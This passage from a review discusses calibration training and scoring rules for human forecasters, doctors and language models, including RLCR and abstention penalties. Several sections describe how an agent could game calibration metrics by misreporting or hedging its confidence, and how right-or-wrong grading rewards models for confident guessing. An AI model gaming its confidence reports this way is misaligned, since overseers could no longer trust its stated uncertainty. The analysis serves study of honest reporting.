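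In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Their forecasts were most accurate when they had compared the event with similar past events. This may be because the comparison helped, or because people made it on questions where a good base rate was easy to find.

The evidence on practice is weaker because the project did not assign it at random. People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which Chang and colleagues attribute to targeted practice. But each forecast counted every day until the person changed it, so someone who updated it as news came in would score better without becoming more skilled. People who had taken part in earlier years did no better than newcomers, and Moore and colleagues found that calibration did not improve with years of experience. These comparisons may hide some learning, since the project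 moved the top 2% of forecasters into a separate group of "superforecasters" after each season.

We can't tell from the project how much feedback helped, because everyone received it. Moore and colleagues suspect it mattered, but they point out that the forecasters were well calibrated from the start, before they could have learned much from their scores. Even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only about 4 points, compared with 9 in Juslin and colleagues' review of earlier studies. The volunteers may have been unusual. Nearly two thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate, and many spent several hours a week on the questions for a few hundred dollars a year.

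Dropout could also have affected the results. Chang and colleagues included only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. If the training led weaker forecasters to quit, or to stay, the trained and untrained groups would no longer be comparable, even though the project had assigned people to them at random.

IARPA chose questions with clear answers that would usually be known within a year, and left out events it considered almost certain or almost impossible. Many questions that matter to governments, by contrast, have no clear answer or take decades to settle. The results show that people can learn to forecast well when someone has already turned a vague worry into a question that can be scored.

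### Intelligence analysts

The tournament was meant to improve intelligence analysis, but its forecasters were volunteers. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course took three to four hours and included six tests, with feedback on individual answers and overall calibration.

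It also taught two techniques. In the first, the analyst imagines a choice between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. She should lower her confidence if she prefers the wheel and raise it if she prefers to bet on her answer. In the second, she assumes that her answer is wrong and tries to explain why.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people, and gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

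The analysts started out overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about their true-or-false answers. After the course, they were less overconfident about the ranges but even more underconfident about the true-or-false answers. Their average overconfidence across both tasks fell from 21 points to 1, but the final average is close to zero because the two opposite errors nearly cancel out. The published averages imply that the analysts were still overconfident about their ranges by roughly 15 to 25 points.

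Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging when they were right. Two other facts support this. Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (a correlation of −0.10), and the course warned much more about overconfidence than underconfidence. But the study did not measure resolution, so the analysts may have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

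A general drop in confidence could be harmful at work. In an earlier study of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, Mandel and Barnes found that analysts were underconfident. An organisation with underconfident analysts would want a course that could raise confidence as well as lower it.

The study had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice. It tested the course as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the practice and feedback. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course, so the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted. The wider ranges carried over from the course's general-knowledge questions on many subjects to questions about cities, but nobody tested whether they carried over to the analysts' own reports.

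### Doctors and difficult cases

Doctors rarely find out whether their diagnoses were right, so feedback seems an obvious way to improve their calibration. An earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues found that feedback improved calibration on easy cases. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tested it on harder cases in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 69 general practice residents to diagnose 12 written cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 9. Half of the residents, chosen at random, saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Both groups worked through the same cases, so the design separates the effect of outcome feedback from that of practice.

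| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 43% | 42% |
| Average confidence, all cases | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Confidence when right | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Confidence when wrong | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Feedback did not significantly improve calibration. The residents who received it were less confident, but mostly about diagnoses they got right. The gap between their confidence in right and wrong diagnoses was 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 in the other group, so feedback may have made their confidence less useful. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Kuhn and colleagues also had to convert a vague nine-point scale into three levels before comparing confidence with accuracy.

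Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the residents noticed they were making mistakes and became more cautious about everything. On easy cases, a similar general change in confidence would look like successful training. A doctor who keeps hearing that she was right can give the same high confidence rating every time and be well calibrated without judging any case individually. A single rating cannot work on harder cases, where some of her diagnoses are right and others are wrong.

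Feedback may also have failed because the cases had little in common. Each of the 12 patients had a different condition, so learning that one patient had heart failure didn't help a resident judge whether the next one's tremor came from multiple sclerosis. Being told the right diagnosis also doesn't show a doctor which symptom should have made her doubt her own. If a case misleads most doctors in the same way, as Koriat's deceptive questions did, she may feel just as sure next time.

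In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) gave people more opportunity to learn about the task. The interns, medical students in at least their fourth year, diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, four for each of four conditions and four of normal chests. One group received no feedback, a second learned whether each answer was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

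| On the new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Confidence (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of feedback improved accuracy, and explanations did not help significantly more than hearing "right" or "wrong". If a confidence rating of 5.7 means 57%, the interns without feedback were overconfident by about 8 points, and the two groups with feedback were slightly underconfident. Confidence rose in both feedback groups, but the overconfidence disappeared because accuracy rose even more. The interns may therefore have learned to read X-rays better without learning to judge their own accuracy better. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two kinds of learning.

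Their main measure of calibration, R², also comes closer to measuring whether better interns were more confident. It could be high even if everyone were 30 points overconfident. On difficult X-rays, R² stayed near zero in all three groups. This seems to agree with Kuhn and colleagues' result, but only two of the ten test images were difficult, so an intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. Scores that coarse would correlate weakly with confidence even if the interns judged themselves well.

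### Language models that practise on past events

A language model can practise forecasting on thousands of events whose outcomes are already known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, this way in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. An automated system turned daily news reports into questions about the events they described. The model could look up earlier articles before giving an answer and a probability. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for accuracy and for a good Brier score.

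Chandak and colleagues report that the training improved accuracy and calibration, and that the better calibration carried over to popular benchmarks outside forecasting. This suggests that practice forecasting world events can also help a model judge its own answers.

*AlphaBet* (2026) describes a training method that uses each event's outcome to score forecasts from several dates before the event, much as the Good Judgment Project scored every day's forecast. On two sets of forecasting questions, this method worked better than using one date per event.

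#### Keeping the answers out

Training a model on past events works only if it has no access to the outcomes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that an outcome may be in the model's pretraining data. A web search may also turn up a later article that reports it. Chandak and colleagues prevented this by using a fixed archive of news instead of the live web. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that lets a model search the web but blocks pages that are too recent or reveal the answer.

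Training questions can give away each other's answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict the winner of the earlier primary. Putting the questions in date order removes this clue but doesn't fully reproduce the task of predicting events further into the future.

The safest check is to test a model on questions that nobody could have answered when its training ended, as the survey recommends.

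#### Better calibration, but far behind the crowd

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. All the questions were settled between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The trained models included Chandak and colleagues' OpenForecaster-8B and a larger version of Qwen3 that Turtel and colleagues had trained on 5,120 questions from news articles.

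"Rescaled" in the table means that Dai and colleagues adjusted the untrained model's probabilities to match how often events had happened in an earlier set of questions. AUROC here measures how well the probabilities separate events that happened from events that did not.

| | Brier score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.185 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
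| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.158 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B, rescaled | 0.137 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Turtel and colleagues' model | 0.137 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

Training about halved the calibration error of both Qwen3 models, but rescaling reduced it at least as much with a fraction of the compute. Training also slightly improved resolution, which rescaling can hardly do. However, averaging ten forecasts from the untrained model on the same question improved resolution at least as much, giving an AUROC of 0.66 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger. Comparing a model before and after training measures the effect of the whole procedure, but doesn't separate the effect of the outcomes from that of practice at reasoning about forecasts.

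Rescaling has the same weakness as the analysts' course. When Dai and colleagues tried it on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another betting site, it made calibration worse, presumably because the correction no longer fitted the questions. Training did not reliably avoid this problem. OpenForecaster-8B was still somewhat better calibrated than the model it came from (an error of 0.09 against 0.12), but Turtel and colleagues' model was worse (0.16 against 0.10). Dai and colleagues' method transferred better. It passes a model's forecast to a small second model, trained on outcomes and human forecasts, that adjusts the probability to suit the question. On Kalshi it reduced the error to 0.06 for both sizes of Qwen3.

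The human crowd was no better calibrated than the best of these models. Its Brier score was much lower because it had better resolution, meaning it was far better at telling which events would happen. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because Dai and colleagues' Polymarket prices run until betting closed and so can reflect late news. A crowd's average is also more accurate than most single forecasters.

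This comparison uses models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with skilled people. A fair test would give current models and experienced forecasters the same open questions and the same news on the same day, and report calibration and resolution separately.

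## Paying for honest probabilities

Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model for a good Brier score, and the Good Judgment Project ranked its volunteers by Brier score. The choice of formula matters because some reasonable-looking formulas reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Proper scoring rules solve this problem in theory, since people get the best expected score by reporting their true probability. In experiments, people often misreport even under these rules. Language models trained with them have become much better calibrated, at least on the kinds of questions they were trained on.

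### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a repair has probability p of working and the agent reports q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the repair works and q² if it fails, so the expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report has no effect on the last term, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. If the repair has a 70% chance of working, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%. A small lie, such as reporting 80% or 60%, raises the average penalty by only 0.01, to 0.22.

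A linear score, which penalizes the gap between report and outcome, encourages exaggerated confidence. A report of 70% gets a penalty of 0.3 if the repair works and 0.7 if it fails. If the true chance is 70%, reporting it honestly gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30. An agent minimizes its average penalty by reporting 100% whenever the chance is above 50% and zero whenever it is below, so training on this score would teach it to stop expressing doubt.

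The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, but its penalty has no upper limit. If q is the reported probability of success, the penalty is −log(q) after a success and −log(1 − q) after a failure. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a failure is 4.6 after a report of 99%, 9.2 after 99.99%, and infinite after 100%. This might suit work where false certainty is disastrous, but a single bad answer can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

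Different proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently because they penalize each error by different amounts. Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends less on the rule. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster who is calibrated in the usual sense, which is based on the Brier score, is also calibrated under every proper scoring rule whose penalties have a limit.

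### Why not pay for calibration itself?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1985) objected that a score for calibration alone is improper over any limited number of forecasts, because it encourages forecasters to hedge. They can score better by ignoring what they know about each case and reporting the more predictable average for a larger group. Developers who want calibrated confidence could create the same incentive if they reward calibration directly.

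Suppose an agent is about to make ten repairs, five with a 90% chance of working and five with a 50% chance. It can report those probabilities or say 70% for every repair. Miscalibration here means the reliability term in Murphy's formula.

| | Honest reports | 70% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected miscalibration | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Hedging by giving all ten repairs the same probability halves the expected miscalibration, because luck affects the hit rate of ten repairs less than the hit rates of two groups of five. The Brier score penalises hedging because it also includes resolution, which measures how well the probabilities separate repairs that succeed from repairs that fail.

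A forecaster can also improve a bad calibration record by misreporting its confidence. For example, if an agent rated ten repairs at 70% and only six worked, it can give 70% to the next four repairs that it is certain will work. Its success rate at that level then rises to ten out of 14, or 71%. Expected calibration error can be gamed in the same way, which makes it a poor reward for a model, though it is still a reasonable measurement.

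### When people see how the payment works

Paying people according to the Brier score can lead a cautious person to report a probability closer to 50% than she believes, so that her payment varies less. Economists therefore developed the binarized scoring rule, in which a better score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however cautious she is about money.

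Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh. A random draw selected either a red or a blue urn. The researchers told the students the chance that the urn was red, such as three in ten, then asked them to report it. A student who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue.

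All the students learned that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. What else they learned varied by group, with about 60 students in each. A report counted as false if it differed from the number the student had just been given.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for any report they considered | 42% | 53% |
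| The same, plus a calculator that combined the chances | 33% | 40% |
| How the prize draw worked, without figures | 25% | 28% |
| Only that accuracy paid best | 22% | 20% |

Showing students the incentive figures nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of the students who saw the figures were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those who knew only that accuracy paid best. Another group started without the figures and saw their chances of winning after each round. Their false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

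The students who saw the figures tended to shift their reports toward 50%. The payment formula makes this tempting. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The gain looks much bigger than the loss, but blue is unlikely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. With the calculator, which showed this overall chance, students did not tend to shift toward 50%, but they still made false reports.

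Danz and colleagues found a similar problem when they paid people by the ordinary quadratic score, which is the Brier score turned into a payment. False reports rose from 26% to 39% when people saw the incentives. Sun (2022) found in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different payment method. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

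The 2022 study also asked people to assess themselves by estimating how likely they were to have come first in a group of four at adding numbers. Among people who did not see the payment figures, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who did, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. The two groups were small (74 and 68 people), but the same shift toward 50% would explain the result. That shift could also hide overconfidence. Someone who feels 80% sure, is right 70% of the time and hedges to 70% will look perfectly calibrated.

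Everyone in the urn experiment could win money for accuracy, so these results don't show that paying people for it is pointless. Earlier studies that Danz and colleagues cite found that proper rules worked better than improper ones, and that either worked better than no payment. In practice, telling people truthfully that accuracy pays best works better than showing them a table of payoffs. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this, since the incentives themselves are supposed to make people honest.

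#### Gains, losses and effort

Whether people stand to win or lose money also affects their confidence. Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had people choose which of two images had the stronger contrast and then rate their confidence. According to the summary in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, 2022), the prospect of a gain raised confidence and the prospect of a loss lowered it, even when the choices were about equally difficult. In the simplest version of the task, which Hoven and colleagues adapted for brain scanning, people learned the stakes only after they had chosen, so the stakes changed their confidence without changing how well they chose.

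Paying people for accurate confidence does not seem to remove this kind of bias. In four experiments reported in *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments*, people earned money for judging probabilities accurately, but the incentives still consistently biased their reports. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found a smaller bias when people had made no choice of their own, which suggests that self-assessment is especially vulnerable to it.

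In theory, people should report the same confidence whether they are paid bonuses or charged fines, because adding the same amount to every payment turns one into the other without changing which report pays best. Lebreton and colleagues' results suggest that people may still report more confidence when the payment is a bonus.

Payment could also help by making people think harder about how sure they are. Lebreton and colleagues found that larger stakes improved some aspects of confidence but also biased it. But in two experiments where people predicted their own memory, *Reducing cheap talk?* found that payment improved resolution only slightly and inconsistently, if at all. However hard people try, they may have little more information about their memory to draw on.

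#### Prizes for the best forecaster

Even with a proper scoring rule, a contest can reward dishonest forecasts if the whole prize goes to whoever has the best score. Suppose 100 people forecast ten events, and everyone knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening. Ninety-nine people say 70% every time, and one says 100%. Her expected Brier score is 0.30, much worse than their 0.21, but she beats them all if at least nine of the events happen, which gives her a 15% chance of the prize. If she had also said 70%, she would have tied with everyone else and had a 1% chance.

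Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed more generally that people who want to beat other forecasters have reason to give more extreme probabilities. Asking more questions reduces this incentive. With 100 events instead of ten, the bold forecaster would win only if at least 86 of them happened, and the chance of that would be far below 1%. The Good Judgment Project promoted its top 2% of forecasters each year, which could have encouraged some exaggeration, but luck mattered less there because people answered many questions.

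### Adding a Brier penalty to a model's reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for correct answers:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer gets a reward of 0.99 if the model is 90% confident and 0.51 if it is 30% confident. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.09 at 30%.

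If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p maximizes the average reward, which is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for other proper scoring rules with limited penalties. The result doesn't hold for the logarithmic score, under which a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence can get a higher reward than an honest attempt.

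The researchers called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that contained the answer, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence.

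Damani and colleagues then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
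| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained with the correctness reward was a weak baseline because it had not been trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline was a second model trained on examples of the first model's right and wrong answers. It was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR on HotpotQA, so most of the improvement there came from learning from outcomes rather than from RLCR's particular method. RLCR had a clearer advantage in resolution on the unfamiliar datasets. It also takes less compute to run because it needs only one model.

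Good calibration was easier to achieve than informative confidence reports, which were only moderately informative even on HotpotQA. The RLCR model's Brier score there was 0.21, and saying 62% every time would have scored about 0.235. That is a skill score of roughly 11%, compared with about 31% for the Weather Service's rain forecasts.

Asking the model to analyze its uncertainty helped much less than rewarding it for accurate confidence. The analysis lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the correctness reward only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis. Similarly, Fischhoff and colleagues' volunteers gained nothing from carefully sorting their answers by how sure they felt.

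### Later tests and a variant

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training them on mathematics problems. They compared it with their own variant, RL-ARC, in which the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning. The variant penalises any gap between the two confidence ratings when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Each table cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

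| | Correctness reward only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9% / 0.40 | 54.8% / 0.22 | 56.5% / 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar tasks | 47.6% / 0.50 | 46.0% / 0.20 | 47.3% / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% / 0.32 | 66.0% / 0.16 | 66.1% / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 47.2% / 0.48 | 51.0% / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5% / 0.35 | 52.1% / 0.29 | 56.7% / 0.25 |
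| Llama-8B, unfamiliar tasks | 40.5% / 0.53 | 42.1% / 0.28 | 43.3% / 0.19 |

RLCR improved calibration in every row, which is good evidence that the original result was not a fluke. But it reduced accuracy on mathematics for all three models, and by more than 7 percentage points for Llama-8B. Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss there (72.7% against 72.9%). Lee and Lee were promoting a rival method and may have had less reason to get the best results from RLCR, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

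Damani and colleagues' proof describes the behaviour that earns the most reward but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so a loss of accuracy doesn't contradict the proof. The RLCR formula suggests one way training could fall short. At any confidence level q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is only 0.2 when the model is 10% confident and zero when its confidence is zero. With the correctness reward, the difference is always 1. A model trained with RLCR therefore has little to gain from finding the right answer on problems where it has learned to expect failure. Neither team tested this explanation.

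RL-ARC was better calibrated and more accurate than RLCR in every row, but its extra penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by reporting 58%. Smaller weights would bring the best report closer to 70%, but it would still be too low. Lowering reported confidence can improve calibration when a model is overconfident, much as a general warning against overconfidence did for the Canadian analysts, but it would harm calibration if the model were already well calibrated.

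The resolution results suggest that RL-ARC sometimes does more than lower confidence. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.83 with RL-ARC and 0.76 with RLCR, and lowering confidence uniformly could not produce that difference. For the other two models, AUROC was almost the same with either method, so their better calibration may have come mainly from lower confidence.

### Do these incentives work better on models than on people?

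On tasks like those in training, a proper reward appears to work better on models than on people. A model doesn't have to understand the formula or be persuaded by a table of payoffs. Even a difference of 0.01 in the average reward can have an effect over thousands of attempts, while the students had little reason to notice such a difference in ten rounds. It also makes no difference whether the reward is a bonus or a fine, because the type of algorithm both teams used compares each attempt with others at the same question, so any constant amount cancels out.

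The comparison is uneven, though. In a session of about 70 minutes, Danz and colleagues tested whether people would report a probability they already knew. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions, and it had to learn the probabilities as well as report them. A closer match to the urn experiment would be to describe the scoring rule in a model's instructions, tell it the chance of red and see whether it reports that number.

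The remaining errors also have different causes. The students knew the right number and reported another, so the incentive had failed. The models' errors on unfamiliar tasks, where calibration error with RLCR was 0.20 to 0.28, occurred on questions the reward had not covered. A proper scoring rule determines which report earns the highest expected reward on the training questions, but not what the model will report on other questions. On some unfamiliar sets, Damani and colleagues' model gave conflicting answers to the same question across attempts, with confidence ratings that added up to more than 100%. Increasing the penalty on the original questions would not teach the model how often it is right about a new subject.

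Training on HotpotQA taught the model to tell its better answers from its worse ones, and this ability carried over to unfamiliar questions, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 on familiar ones. But its stated confidence no longer matched its success rate, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Developers could correct much of that error by checking a sample of answers on the new task and relabelling each confidence level with the success rate they find. Models trained on mathematics would benefit less, because they were worse at telling good answers from bad ones on unfamiliar tasks. Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.54 on those tasks.

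## Penalties for wrong answers and the choice not to answer

Damani and colleagues' model always had to answer, however unsure it was. In many exams, students can leave a question blank, and a chatbot can say "I don't know". Researchers call this abstention. When abstaining is an option, the person or model has to use their confidence to decide whether an answer is likely enough to be right. In exams with penalties for errors, people often skip questions they would gain by answering. Language models tend to answer too often, though a small change in their instructions can make them refuse to answer nearly every question.

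### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a blank, and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right can expect this many points from giving it:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the penalty sets the confidence above which answering pays.

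| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected points from an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating such thresholds in the tests that developers give to language models. Their preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), corrects the penalty to 3. It also points out that a test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving t points for a blank and nothing for an error.

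Formula scoring, the traditional penalty in multiple-choice exams, takes away 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with k options. This puts the confidence threshold for answering at 1/k, the chance that a blind guess is right. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point and the threshold is 20%. A blind guess gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and gains about 0.06 points on average by guessing. Formula scoring only cancels the benefit of blind guessing, and doesn't give students a reason to answer only when they are fairly sure.

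Some exams set the threshold a little lower or higher. India's medical entrance exam, NEET, gives 4 points for a right answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at 20%. Its questions have four options, so even a blind guess gains points on average. The AMC mathematics contests in the United States give 6 points for a right answer and 1.5 for a blank on questions with five options, so a student needs to be more than 25% sure for answering to be the better choice.

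An overconfident person or model will apply the right rule for deciding when to answer, but to a confidence estimate that is too high. The coding agent in the first section was 90% confident in each of 50 repairs, of which 80% worked, and 60% confident in each of another 50, of which 30% worked. Suppose it can withhold a repair, and submits one only when its confidence is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Total score using its stated confidence | Total score using its true success rates |
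|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 |
| 85% | −17 | 0 |

Overconfidence doesn't lower the agent's score at the 75% threshold, because the agent would submit the same repairs without it. It does lower the score when the threshold lies between the agent's estimated chance of success and its actual success rate.

### Students who leave too many blanks

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, used decision theory to work out what students should do under formula scoring. A student who wants the highest expected score should never leave a blank, since a blind guess doesn't change the expected score and a guess based on partial knowledge raises it. Real students leave blanks anyway, and when researchers have asked them to go back and answer the questions they skipped, they have usually done better than chance.

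Although people are generally overconfident, they may still skip questions they would gain from answering. Even with an accurate sense of the odds, some people wouldn't answer, because they dislike the risk of losing a point more than they value the chance of gaining one. People may also know more than they realise when they feel they are guessing. In Koriat's study of foreign words, participants were right 54% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess, which would slightly raise their score on average under formula scoring.

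Differences in willingness to guess can make a test unfair. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave volunteers practice history questions from SAT subject tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, women skipped more questions than men, though they knew as much and were as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions got lower scores than equally knowledgeable people who guessed.

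Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam, where the stakes were higher than in Baldiga's experiment. In *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that the change greatly reduced the gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high performers. Because the study compares years before and after the reform, other changes could have affected the result, but it agrees with Baldiga's.

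The SAT, the American university entrance exam, dropped its quarter-point penalty in 2016. The College Board, which runs the exam, said it wanted to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. Without a penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so the best strategy for both cautious and bold students is to answer every question. However, more of each score comes from lucky guesses, and examiners can no longer infer anything from a blank about what a student knows.

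### Which answers people hold back

In daily life people can usually choose what to report, as when a witness describes only what she is sure she saw. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) modelled this choice in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. In their model, a person finds the best answer she can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability is above a threshold. The threshold depends on incentives, such as the penalty for an error. The accuracy of what she reports therefore depends on how much she remembers, how well she judges her answers, and where she sets the threshold.

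Suppose two people would each get 50 out of 100 questions right if they had to answer them all, but each skips the 50 she is less sure of. The first is good at telling which of her answers are right. She would get 80% of the questions she answers right, and 20% of those she skips. Skipping therefore raises her accuracy on the questions she answers from 50% to 80%, and she loses only ten right answers. The second is poor at telling which of her answers are right, and her figures are 55% and 45%. Skipping raises her accuracy by only five points, and she loses 22 or 23 right answers.

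Koriat and Goldsmith had participants answer every general-knowledge question and rate their confidence, then answer again for money with the option of skipping. Participants' confidence almost perfectly predicted which questions they answered in the second round. When an error cost ten times what a right answer earned, they gave fewer answers and a higher share were right. But the option of skipping did little for accuracy on deceptive questions, where confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

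Exams can also reward students for reporting doubt without asking them to leave questions blank. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed certainty-based marking, in which students answer every question and choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer.

| Certainty | Right answer | Wrong answer | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
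| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

A student who is 75% sure of an answer can expect 0.75 points for marking it low certainty, 1 for medium and 0.75 for high, so reporting certainty honestly earns the most points. A wrong answer at low certainty loses no points, so a student never gains by leaving a blank. The examiner sees an answer to every question and how much the student trusts it, whereas a blank would hide an answer that may well have been right. Gardner-Medwin reported no gender bias in the marks.

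### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Developers mostly compare language models on tests that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still produce confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations. Such tests favour guessing, as do the right-or-wrong training rewards in the first section. A model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same knowledge but doesn't answer when it is uncertain. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

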